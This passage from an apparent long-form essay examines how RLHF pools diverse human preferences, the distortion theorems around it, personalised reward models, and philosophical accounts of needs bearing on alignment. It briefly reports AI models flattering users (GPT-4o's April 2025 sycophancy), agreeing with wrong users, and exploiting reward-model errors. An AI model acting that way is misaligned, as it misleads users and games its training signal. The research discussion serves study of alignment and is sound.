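Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched the internal activity of two models for the source of such choices. They found a pattern that predicted which tasks a model would choose. In one of the models, strengthening this pattern for one task and weakening it for the other could raise the chance of choosing the first from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. When they told a model that it adored cheese, the pattern became stronger for tasks about cheese. When they told a model to play an evil character, the pattern became stronger for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. They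 found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underlying all the characters the models played.

A language model can talk and choose like someone who loves knowledge, then choose quite differently when a user gives it another role. Human needs don't change so easily. An actor who plays a hermit all evening, for example, still needs company afterwards.

### What people want and what they call good

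Even if a model kept the preferences it learned from people, those preferences might not match what people want. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), John Wentworth distinguishes a person's values (roughly, what they yearn for when they imagine it) from goodness (roughly, what other people tell them to value). A gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality may learn to feel ashamed, but he will still be attracted to men.

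The two overlap more than this example suggests. Steven Byrnes replied that a 12-year-old girl may love a style of dress because older girls she admires wear it, and Wentworth agreed that this can become one of her own values. Another reader said that shopping for a sick friend felt just annoying, even though he fully endorsed helping sick friends. His example shows that yearning is too narrow a test of what someone values. Taylor similarly argued that regarding a goal as higher differs from wanting it more.

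Models learn from human writing, which contains both what people want and what they call good, and companies then train them to give answers that people approve of. Their preferences seem to reflect both people's wants and their ideas of good behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that models avoided obscene questions even more strongly than harmful ones. Many people enjoy obscene jokes, so the models seem to have picked up this aversion from ideas of good behaviour. Their dislike of tedious work, such as alphabetising, seems closer to what people want, since few people are taught to avoid such work.

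Training can also produce different preferences from similar text. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that six models all moved towards their own opinions when users asked them for advice, but by very different amounts. This supports part of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about where goals come from. An agent does not come to value knowledge as an end just because curiosity is useful. Whether it does depends on its history, which for people includes evolution and upbringing, and for a language model includes human writing and what its developers chose to reward.

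Their argument does not settle what that history will produce in more capable systems. A model that learned from people might come to value discovery and go on valuing it, or it might learn only how people who value discovery talk. Asking the model would not distinguish these cases, since it would give the same answer either way. A better test would be to give it a long task with many chances to investigate something useless, and see whether it ever did so without being asked.

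## What happens when an AI is trained on one objective for people who differ?

Suppose a hundred people ask a chatbot the same mathematics question. Sixty want the answer. The other forty need to understand it and would rather have an explanation that guides them towards the answer. If the company knew which group each person was in, it could give them the response that suits them. More often, companies combine everyone's feedback into a single set of scores and train the model on that.

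### From many choices to one set of scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading labs use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that someone chooses answer A over answer B:

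P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two answers for that person, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the one they value more. If β is 0, they are equally likely to choose either answer, and if β is very large, they nearly always choose the one they value more, even when the difference is tiny.

The developers don't know anyone's utilities, so they look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, as if one person had made all of them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user". If 60 per cent of the choices favour A over B, the mythical user mildly prefers A and picks B 40 per cent of the time, even if every real user firmly prefers one or the other.

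Finally, the developers train the language model to maximise

average score − λ × KL,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved away from those of a reference model, often an earlier version of the same model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty the model may exploit errors in the reward model. The penalty builds up roughly word by word. If the reference model gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the new model gives it 0.4, choosing that word adds λ × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4λ.

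### Sixty users against forty

Suppose 60% of people value a direct answer at 1 and a guided explanation at 0.9, because the explanation takes them only a little more time. The other 40% value the direct answer at 0 and the explanation at 1. The average utility is 0.60 for the direct answer and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 for the explanation, so if only one kind of answer is possible, the explanation is much better.

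Whether the reward model ranks it higher depends on β:

| β | Sixty choosing the direct answer | Forty choosing the direct answer | All choices for the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 61% | 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 73% | almost 0% | 44% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 0% | 60% |

With two answers, the one people pick in more than half of the pooled choices gets the higher score. The explanation scores higher when β is 4.6 or 10, but the direct answer scores higher when β is 50, even though everyone's utilities are the same. The result changes at a β of about 16.

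At lower values of β, the explanation wins because the sixty care so little that they often choose it themselves. How much the forty care hardly matters. If they minded the direct answer only half as much, valuing it at 0.5 instead of 0, its share of the choices at a β of 10 would rise only from 43.9 to 44.1 per cent. Strength of need affects the reward model only through noise in people's choices, so once someone chooses the same way nearly every time, caring more makes almost no difference.

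The consistency of people's choices is a poor measure of how much something matters to them. A woman who always picks the blue pen over the black one may hardly care, but under the Bradley-Terry formula her consistency would suggest a strong preference. If users are as consistent about small conveniences in a chatbot's answers, β is in effect high where little is at stake, and pooling comes closer to counting how many users prefer each answer.

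### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave an early analysis in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing or what standard they are applying.

In their example, a company asks its customers to rate a chatbot that helps with college applications. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college, so the company trains the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

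Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if there is enough data and every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a well-known voting rule, which here scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that developers end up using a voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

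Adding a third answer can reverse how the Borda count ranks the first two. Suppose everyone always chooses the answer they value more, and the company adds a short hint as a third option. The sixty rank the direct answer first, the explanation second and the hint last. The forty rank the explanation first, the hint second and the direct answer last. The direct answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. The explanation wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the direct answer and all of those with the hint, an average of 70 per cent. The explanation now comes first, though it would have lost without the hint and nobody has changed their mind about the original two answers. This violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

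It also gives people a reason to lie. If more than twenty of the sixty claimed to prefer the hint to the explanation, the explanation's average would fall below 60 per cent and the direct answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues used results from voting theory to show that annotators, the people whose choices train the model, can have this kind of incentive.

They proposed estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Ideally, the explanation would get a narrow range and the direct answer a wide one, because some people value the direct answer highly and others not at all. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. It detected the conflict between the two standards without being given any information about it. A developer who knows that people disagree may see that the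 average can't be trusted, but still won't know which people need which answer.

### How much can pooling cost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by what they call distortion. They divide the average utility of the best possible policy by the average utility of the policy that training produces, and take the worst case over all possible populations. In the example, if the model gives everyone direct answers, the ratio is 0.94/0.60, or about 1.57.

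Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. They suggest that a person might choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1 per cent of the time. That would make β about 4.6 and the limit about 2.34.

The proof uses populations whose choices give no information about which answer is best on average. For example, suppose one user in a hundred values a particular answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other ninety-nine value that answer at 0 and every other answer at about 0.0043. With β at 4.6, the particular answer wins half of its comparisons, because the one user's strong preference for it offsets the slight preferences of the other ninety-nine against it. Comparisons between any two of the other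 answers also split evenly. The particular answer is worth about 2.3 times as much on average as any other, but no method can identify it from these comparisons.

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. But this guarantee covers only the worst case. When β is 50, Nash learning would give the hundred users direct answers too, because 60 per cent of their choices favour direct answers.

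RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, its distortion can reach about β when β is large, but never exceeds the square of the limit above. That square is about 5.5 when β is 4.6. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem.

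A case like the one behind this result shows how a small minority can skew the reward model. Let β be 10, and suppose nearly everyone values answer C at 1, answer A at 0.1 and answer B at 0. One user in 5,000 values B at 1 and the other two at 0. On average, A is worth about 500 times as much as B. But suppose the company nearly always compares A and B with C, and hardly ever with each other. Most people choose C so reliably that these comparisons barely reveal their preference for A over B, while the few who love B choose it over C almost every time. Against C, B wins about 245 comparisons in a million and A wins about 223, so the reward model scores B above A. If the reference model almost never writes answers like C, the penalty prevents the new model from writing many of them. That leaves A and B, and the new model is trained to give B.

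In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show that, under some simplifying assumptions, RLHF takes a weighted average of people's utilities that gives the least weight to the most predictable people. In one of their examples, 70 per cent of users value an option at 1 and 30 per cent value it at −M, while all of them value the alternative at 0. RLHF favours the option however large M is.

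One proposal is to train the reward model only to match which answer the majority chose, ignoring the size of the majority. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation based on real users, where symmetry was not guaranteed, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. However, symmetry fails when a minority needs something that matters little to the majority. At a β of 50, most choices favour the direct answer, so the new method would also recommend it.

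### The reply

The case of A, B and C depends on people mostly comparing answers with C, which the reference model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF would do if people compared answers from the reference model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) settled this question for a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers.

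Oko and colleagues prove that without a mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, so no method can improve on RLHF by more than a constant factor. With a mismatch, in a typical setting, the distortion also grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how far the two sources differ. That logarithm is about 3 if some answers are 20 times as common in one source as in the other, and about 10 if they are 22,000 times as common. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

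The two papers are consistent, and how well RLHF does depends on where the comparisons come from. A company avoids the exponential loss if it asks people to compare answers from the model it is about to train, but it might not if it reuses comparisons of another model's answers. However, this favorable result is about average utility. The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and "utilitarian" here refers to how much utility there is, regardless of who gets it.

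Suppose ninety users value a direct answer at 1 and an explanation at 0.5, while ten value the direct answer at 0 and the explanation at 1. The direct answer has the higher average value, 0.90 against 0.55. A system that always gives direct answers therefore has no distortion, but ten of the hundred users get no value from it.

### Different answers for different people

The results so far assume that everyone gets answers from the same policy. But chatbots with user accounts often have some information about the person asking. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this information to improve on any single policy. If half the users value only answer A and half value only answer B, no fixed mixture can do better than an average of 0.5, but giving each group its favourite answer achieves an average of 1.

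Training a separate model for each group works only if the groups don't overlap. A user may be a nurse, a beginner at mathematics and a native Spanish speaker, but can receive only one answer. Ten overlapping groups could produce 1,024 combinations, most with too few people to learn from. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one policy that takes all of a user's groups into account. As the data grow, every group gets the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The data needed rise only slowly with the number of groups, but the guarantee for a group that makes up 1 per cent of users takes about a hundred times as many comparisons in total as the guarantee for the whole population.

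They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 with Nash learning. The ratings let researchers check how much people liked what they got, but four coffees are far simpler than the answers a chatbot can write.

The developers must also name the groups before training and be able to tell who belongs to them. A company might know that Ben is a student and that he lives in Leeds. If the need to understand things for oneself is as common among students and people in Leeds as among everyone else, neither fact helps the company tell whether Ben has it. The guarantee for students would still hold, but it would compare the answers Ben receives with the best fixed policy for students in general.

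Personalised reward models don't need named groups, because they learn about each user from that user's own choices. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses models in which everybody shares the same list of features but has their own weights. Like Kolm's common function, these models put the differences between people inside the formula.

For the mathematics question, suppose the features are convenience and understanding. The direct answer scores 1 for convenience and 0 for understanding, and the explanation scores 0.9 and 1. Someone who gives all the weight to convenience values the direct answer at 1 and the explanation at 0.9, as the sixty do. Someone who gives all the weight to understanding values them at 0 and 1, as the forty do. Once the system has learned someone's weights, it can predict which answer would suit them, even for a new question.

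The system has to learn the features as well as the weights, and Kang shows that this requires the right kind of variety among users. If everyone in the data cares only about convenience, the system can't learn from their choices how much understanding an answer provides, so it has no basis for choosing an answer for Ben when he arrives. Roughly, the users' weights must together cover every feature that could change which answer is best for someone. Kang proves that when they do, a simple learning method has a bounded total loss, however long it runs. When they don't, the loss keeps growing for every method in a broad class, though only logarithmically. The proof assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by at least some fixed amount.

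So including people with unusual needs in the training data lets the company serve others like them. But the company has to record who made each choice, which pooled training does not require, and it needs enough choices from each person. Kang simulated ten users over 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 each. Most of the mistakes came early, but few people would answer even a few hundred such questions. Results in practice are also mixed. Kang cites studies in which personalised models did better, and a 2025 study by Rezk and others in which models without personalisation often did as well or better.

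Personalisation also doesn't help when one decision affects many people, such as how a food charity distributes its donations. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Suppose the ninety and the ten had to share one policy, and the company wanted everyone to average at least 0.3. It could give explanations 30 per cent of the time. The ten would then average 0.3 and the ninety 0.85, and the overall average would fall from 0.90 to about 0.80. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and the result depends on how accurate the utilities are.

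### Preferences, values and needs

The theorems treat utilities as given, but researchers estimate them from choices. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what alignment researchers think such choices reveal. They started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that focused on aligning AI to values. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

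A review of 94 papers found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87 per cent, and 91 per cent did not specify which group's values they meant. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated the answers.

The high figures for preferences and utility maximisation partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose their sample. They looked for papers that cited well-known work on RLHF, and they acknowledge that RLHF maximises utility by design. The sample also predates the work on distortion. The 91 per cent figure is more informative, because nothing about RLHF prevents researchers from saying whose preferences they collected.

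Readers also agreed only 54 per cent of the time about whether a paper treated value as one thing or many. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.218. The review is therefore weak evidence about how many alignment researchers believe in a single scale of value. Kappa was nearly as low, at 0.221, for whether a paper defined values, although readers agreed on that 75 per cent of the time. They agreed about 85 per cent of the time on preferences and on utility maximisation.

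The proofs show that if people's utilities differ and they choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, pooling their choices can hide how much is at stake for some of them. But the proofs are about preferences, which are only a stand-in for needs here, so they don't show that what is hidden is a need. The forty people in the example need, by assumption, to understand the answer for themselves, but they would make the same choices if they merely enjoyed explanations or had a teacher who insisted on them.

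The choices alone also don't show how much one person's loss matters compared with another's. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same β. If Ben chooses more consistently than Ana, the formula implies that he cares more, but he may just read the answers more carefully. A different β for each person could explain the same choices without any difference in how much they care. This is the problem of interpersonal comparison again. If Fardell is right that some needs are non-substitutable, averaging utilities is the wrong calculation even when they are comparable.

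People also choose things that do them no good. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users so much that it praised one who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as an example of how training on human feedback can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. A personalised reward model could make this worse by learning which flattery each user likes.

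The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A student with a mathematics exam in June may ask for the direct answer every evening in March because she is tired. She needs the explanation as much as Ben does, but any reward model trained on her choices would group her with the sixty.

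## Which needs should a shared objective cover?

The tired student asks for the answer but needs the explanation. A company that wants its chatbot to serve her has to decide whether to prioritize what she asks for or what she needs, and a government faces similar decisions whenever it divides a budget. Philosophers have tested possible rules for making these decisions on two cases in which people put something else above their own health.

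### The monument and the library

In "Preference and Urgency" (1975), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Judging by what he would give up, he wants the monument more than he wants to eat well. But Scanlon denied that this gives him as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help getting enough to eat, even if both required the same sacrifice from other people. The urgency of a claim depends on more than how much someone wants the thing.

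An example from James Griffin suggests the opposite verdict. A group of scholars would rather extend their library than have the exercise equipment their health needs, and it would be odd to insist on the equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a warning against paternalism. The scholars' own well-being is at stake, so they should judge how much their health matters compared with their work.

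A shared objective based on the strength of people's preferences would fund the library, but also the monument. The man would get food if the objective put basic needs first, but the scholars would also get treadmills they don't want.

Part of the difference is how much harm is at stake. Hunger is serious and only food relieves it, whereas a scholar without a treadmill can go for a run. A funder might well hesitate if the scholars planned to pay for the extension by skipping meals.

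The cases also raise different questions. Scanlon asked what other people owe the man. In the scholars' case, someone will help anyway, and the question is who decides what form the help takes. Suppose the man's neighbours gave him enough money for food and he spent it on stone. They might think him foolish, but they would have no right to seize the stone and deliver rice instead. So one can accept both verdicts by saying that needs determine how much help people can claim, but people decide for themselves how to use it. This division doesn't work for help that people can't exchange, such as a hospital bed, and it doesn't settle whose needs count.

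### Whose needs give them a claim on the public?

Doyal and Gough argue that everyone should be guaranteed the means to meet the basic needs all people share. *Lists and thresholds* (Gough, 2003) summarises their reasoning. Every society expects its members to carry out duties, such as working or looking after children. It is inconsistent to expect this of people without making sure they have what they need to do it. In a large society most people are strangers to one another, so they need institutions to provide this guarantee.

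This argument explains why the monument builder can claim a meal but not marble, since society hasn't told him to build anything. It also sets a low standard, because Ana can hold a job and pay her taxes without writing another song. And it seems to leave out people society expects nothing from, such as someone with advanced dementia, who needs food as much as anyone.

David Miller once derived needs from a person's plan of life, an account he later abandoned. It counted more things as needs than his later standard does. A man whose whole plan was to build a monument would have needed stone as much as food, and people with the grandest plans would have had the largest claims. Miller's later standard covers only what a person needs for a minimally decent life in their own society, which includes the man's food but not his monument.

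Soran Reader saw no reason why a need should count for less because few people share it. She thought a need creates an actual demand only when there is a moral relationship between the person in need and the person who could help. On this view, Luis might owe his sister a quiet room to write in even if the town does not. To explain why people must rescue strangers, Reader counted even a brief encounter as a relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that someone who finds an unconscious stranger only happens to be nearby, so extreme need seems to create obligations by itself.

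Kimberley Brownlee argues that social connection is a basic need, and that there is a general duty to keep company with people who have no one else. She rejects the compromise that everyone must meet grave needs, while only people who already have ties to someone must meet that person's needs for things like love and moral support.

Rarity alone is a poor reason for the public to ignore a need. Ronald Dworkin proposed deciding what health care a state should provide by asking what insurance most people would buy if they didn't know what their own medical needs would be. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition that costs $4,000 a year to treat. Cover would cost each person 40 cents a year. Most people fear illness, so nearly everyone would presumably buy it, and under Dworkin's method the state would provide the treatment. But few people would insure against discovering a vocation for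 building monuments, because they can hardly imagine having one. The method therefore neglects rare needs that most people don't understand.

Even with a short list of needs, a planner must decide how to share when there isn't enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one person is 1,000 kilocalories a day short of an adequate diet and another is 500 short, but there are only 600 to give out. Sharing them in proportion to need gives the hungrier person 400 and the other 200, which leaves shortfalls of 600 and 300. Making the shortfalls equal, at 450 each, means giving 550 to the hungrier person and 50 to the other. The planner can do these sums because both people lack the same thing, but no common unit measures Ana's songs and Ben's mathematics. The lack of a common unit is a practical reason to keep higher needs off a public list, even if they are just as real.

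### Capabilities and needs

Amartya Sen thought that a government should look at what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities, and let them choose among these. Fardell (2020), in *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs*, divides Sen's case against focusing on needs into three complaints: that this focus covers only the means to a minimal life, treats people as passive recipients, and ignores how much people differ in what they can do with the same resources.

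Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a list of ten central capabilities and argued that every government should guarantee each one up to a threshold. They include health, friendship, play and the ability to think critically about one's own life. More of one does not make up for the lack of another. Nussbaum also included the ability to produce religious, literary and musical works of one's own choice, so the state must make sure that the monument builder can express his faith as well as eat, though he may choose not to eat. The state need not pay for this particular monument if he has other ways to express his faith.

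Nussbaum's list serves Ana better than Doyal and Gough's because it mentions music. It also allows the scholars to choose their library, as long as they are already above the threshold for health. If they were below the threshold for both health and education and could fix only one, they could not use the list to decide which, because Nussbaum treats all ten items as equally fundamental.

Defenders of the concept of needs reply that Sen caricatured it. People need to do things as well as have them, and nobody else can make friends or practise the piano for them. They can also need freedoms. Needs don't have to be minimal either, and Frances Stewart and Paul Streeten, leading theorists of the basic needs approach to development, included whatever is essential to a "full life". Fardell concedes that basic needs programmes mostly delivered material goods, so Sen's criticism fits the practice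 better than the theory.

Capabilities have their own weakness, because many of them don't matter. Being able to buy a fancy sports car is a capability, but nobody wrongs a person by failing to provide it. Nussbaum decides which capabilities governments must guarantee by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires, which is very close to asking what people need. Fardell doesn't want to replace either idea with the other. Many capabilities aren't needs, but those that are have the strongest claim to be on a public list.

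Critics of both approaches worry about paternalism, because somebody has to write the list. According to Gough, Nussbaum answers that many of the traditions such lists offend are paternalist too. She adds that anyone who objects in the name of choice already accepts one universal value, the opportunity to think and choose for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the people in need can help decide what they need and how to provide it. It adds that choice isn't always worth protecting. For example, when a village gets clean water, there is no reason to keep the polluted well open just to give the villagers a choice.

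Fardell suggests reading a public list as a generalisation about the kinds of things people in a group need, not as a claim that each person needs every item. Griffin gives the example of someone for whom accomplishment would bring so much anxiety that it isn't worth having. A list that includes accomplishment can still be good, as long as nobody forces this person to accomplish things. This reading accommodates people who don't need everything on the list, but it doesn't help people who need something the list omits.

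### A floor above preferences

A chatbot can help a man design a monument without leaving anyone else with less food. So for most AI systems, the scholars' question about who decides comes up more often than Scanlon's question about who owes what. Scanlon's question does arise when a system ranks grant applications or distributes aid.

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should stop training AI on pooled preferences and hold it to a fixed floor instead. A system should aim at competence, which includes solving the user's actual problem, but it must stay accurate, honest and lawful, and refuse any task it can't do within these limits. Above the floor, it should adapt to people's customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how much weight to give to family duty.

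The floor is a set of standards for the system's conduct, not a list of things people must have. The system would give Scanlon's man competent help with his monument and accurate information about what his diet will do to him. It would also help the scholars plan their library. Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs to the user unless an external benchmark shows that one side is straightforwardly correct. A nutritionist can measure whether the man's diet is adequate, but no measurement shows that he should prefer an adequate diet to honouring his god.

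Kazeev and Phan also have a good answer to one kind of paternalism, which is lying to people for their own good. A system designed only for results could benefit from lying, since patients are more likely to stick to a treatment if they have too much confidence in it. Kazeev and Phan rule out such lies by making honesty a limit on what the system may do, instead of one goal among several. The system could choose what to emphasise to the monument builder, but it couldn't exaggerate the danger to frighten him into eating.

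A need that few people share counts the same as any other, as long as the person states it as a goal. But this doesn't settle which goal to serve when a student wants both to finish her homework tonight and to pass in June, because an accurate, honest and lawful system could serve either.

*Position* does not report any test of the floor. Most of its evidence is meant to show that people's preferences can be bad guides. Some of this evidence is strong, such as the finding that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. Weaker evidence includes a survey, cited by Kazeev and Phan, in which 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. People who agree with that may be describing their country, not saying how they want it to work.

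### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. People already expect different things of a doctor, a shop assistant and a friend.

This fits the two cases well. A system that distributes emergency aid could use a standard that puts food before monuments, while the man's personal assistant could help him choose the stone. A planning tool for the scholars' college would follow the scholars' wishes. It might mention their health once and then continue with the drawings.

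Whether a shared objective covers a rare need depends on how people negotiate it. If the majority decides, people with unusual needs will often lose. Scanlon later built a moral theory on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and negotiating by this test would protect some of them. Diabetics could reasonably reject an aid standard that ignored insulin, however few they were. The monument builder could object too, but hungry people could object much more strongly to putting his stone before their food.

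Kazeev and Phan accept much of the criticism of preferences but distrust the proposed remedy of negotiated standards. If the people negotiating think bribery is normal, the standards they agree on may permit it. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors could exclude such results in advance, but the outcome would then depend on more than negotiation.

The case for this proposal is philosophical, and the nearest practical evidence comes from experiments with public input. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) describes one in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a thousand demographically representative people to draft principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and performed equally well on benchmarks. The result is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test whether the model met people's needs. The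 sample could also miss rare needs, since a need that one in a thousand people have would be represented by only one participant on average.

The companies also make the final decisions. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its rules for model behaviour where public opinion differed. But it rejected some proposals, including customised political content, because of the risks.

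### Structured accounts of values

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers lose too much information when they record only what people choose. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. But written principles can mean almost anything, such as the principle that the AI should be fun, which came from an experiment in public drafting.

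The proposed "thick models of value" record how a person's values fit together and what those values are for. One version treats a value as something a person attends to when making a meaningful choice, and not merely as a means to something else. If a user asked for help with "healthy living", an AI system using this version would find out whether she cared about enjoying movement or about her blood test results.

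Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tried this by having a language model interview Americans about hard questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who began with a verdict from the Bible often realized, on reflection, that they cared about something more widely shared, such as whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" and used it to find the values that people collectively considered wisest.

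An interview like this would show that the monument is an act of devotion and not a whim, which a list of the man's purchases might not show. It would also show that the scholars' love of learning is not a whim. But it might miss basic needs, which Scanlon thought most urgent. People usually want food as a means to staying alive and well, so a method that filters out mere means could describe the man's faith in detail without recording that he is hungry. A developer would have to add basic needs from another source.

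A value that only a few people hold would still appear in the graph, but it would have influence only if other people thought it wise. Someone who has never felt drawn to composing may not see why anyone would give up a promotion for it. Comparing values one situation at a time helps, because participants can agree that devotion to music matters a great deal for a musician.

In the study, 89 per cent of participants agreed that both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is impressive for such a divisive subject and is evidence that people accept the method, but it does not show that an AI system built on it would serve them better. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

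### Flourishing as a target

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI systems should support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. They compare this to the work of a doctor, who does more than prevent disease and follow the patient's instructions. They take flourishing to include health, meaning, character and close relationships, in proportions that vary between people and cultures.

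This is the most ambitious of the proposals and the one most open to paternalism, as Laukkonen and colleagues recognise. As a safeguard, they would let users and communities decide what the system should aim for. Some people may want a system that just follows instructions, while others may authorise one to hold them to their long-term goals. If the student had told her chatbot in January to make her work through problems herself, it could refuse her the answer in March without imposing anyone else's idea of her good. She would presumably need to be able to change her mind, though, and the arrangement may not last long if she can do so at eleven at night, when she wants the answer.

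The scholars would again get their library. The monument builder could include his monument in his own idea of flourishing, and the system would support it, though it might raise the subject of his health. Laukkonen and colleagues list as an open question when a system may resist a user's request for the sake of the user's long-term good.

In principle, user-written goals suit rare needs better than any public list could, but developers would have difficulty measuring success. Long studies of users' lives are hard to run, so Laukkonen and colleagues suggest watching for short-term changes in autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs of self-determination theory. A man absorbed in his monument might do well on all three while going hungry. If Ana gave up songwriting for pottery, her scores might stay the same even though she had lost something pottery doesn't replace.

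Laukkonen and colleagues have not shown that training for flourishing makes anyone's life better. They reason partly by analogy with positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, whose methods have reduced some psychiatric symptoms. They say existing tests of whether AI supports flourishing mostly ask a model single questions, and they call for studies that follow users over time.

### When a system changes the people it serves

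Even if a developer finds out exactly what someone needs, the system may then change those needs. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form many of their preferences through the interactions in which others try to observe them. For example, after a difficult choice, people often value the option they chose more than they did before. YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over one weekend.

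Kanwal and Tran therefore treat a person's preferences as one of the things a system affects, alongside the world and the person's beliefs. The system should try to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

- It should not set someone's immediate wants against their deeper commitments.
- The person should approve of the outcome afterwards.
- It should not shift preferences too far or too fast.
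- It should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

To limit its influence on preferences, they compare the person's expected preferences with the system, θ_t, to what they would have been under some baseline, θ⁰_t. If d measures the distance between the two, then at every time t

d(θ_t, θ⁰_t) ≤ δ,

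and the sum of these distances over time must stay within a total budget.

Suppose we score someone's taste for long articles from 0 to 1, and it would stay at 0.60 without a certain video app. The app lowers the score by 0.05 a week, so after three weeks the gap between the scores with and without the app is 0.15. If δ is 0.12, the app breaks the limit in the third week. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap, however quickly it opened. If an app lowered the score by 0.10 overnight and then had no further effect, the gap would never exceed δ.

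The baseline matters as much as the numbers. Good teachers change what their pupils care about, so judging an AI tutor against having no tutor would rule out much of what makes tutoring worthwhile. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor.

A known problem with asking for the person's approval afterwards is that a system could gain it by changing his values. If it talked the monument builder out of his religion, he would then be glad to have eaten properly. Limits on how much a system may influence people should prevent that, but someone has to set them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a strict limit could also protect preferences that grew out of addiction or discrimination.

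Their framework is a sketch without experiments, and it concerns preferences, which can change when needs don't. If Deci and Ryan are right that everyone needs relatedness, a chatbot can't remove a lonely man's need for company. It can only meet the need, leave it unmet or weaken his wish to do anything about it. Personal needs are more vulnerable because they can be removed. If Ana's need to write songs comes from her commitment to songwriting, a system that gradually wore away the commitment would also remove the need, and her later answers wouldn't show the loss.

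### Do chatbots meet psychological needs?

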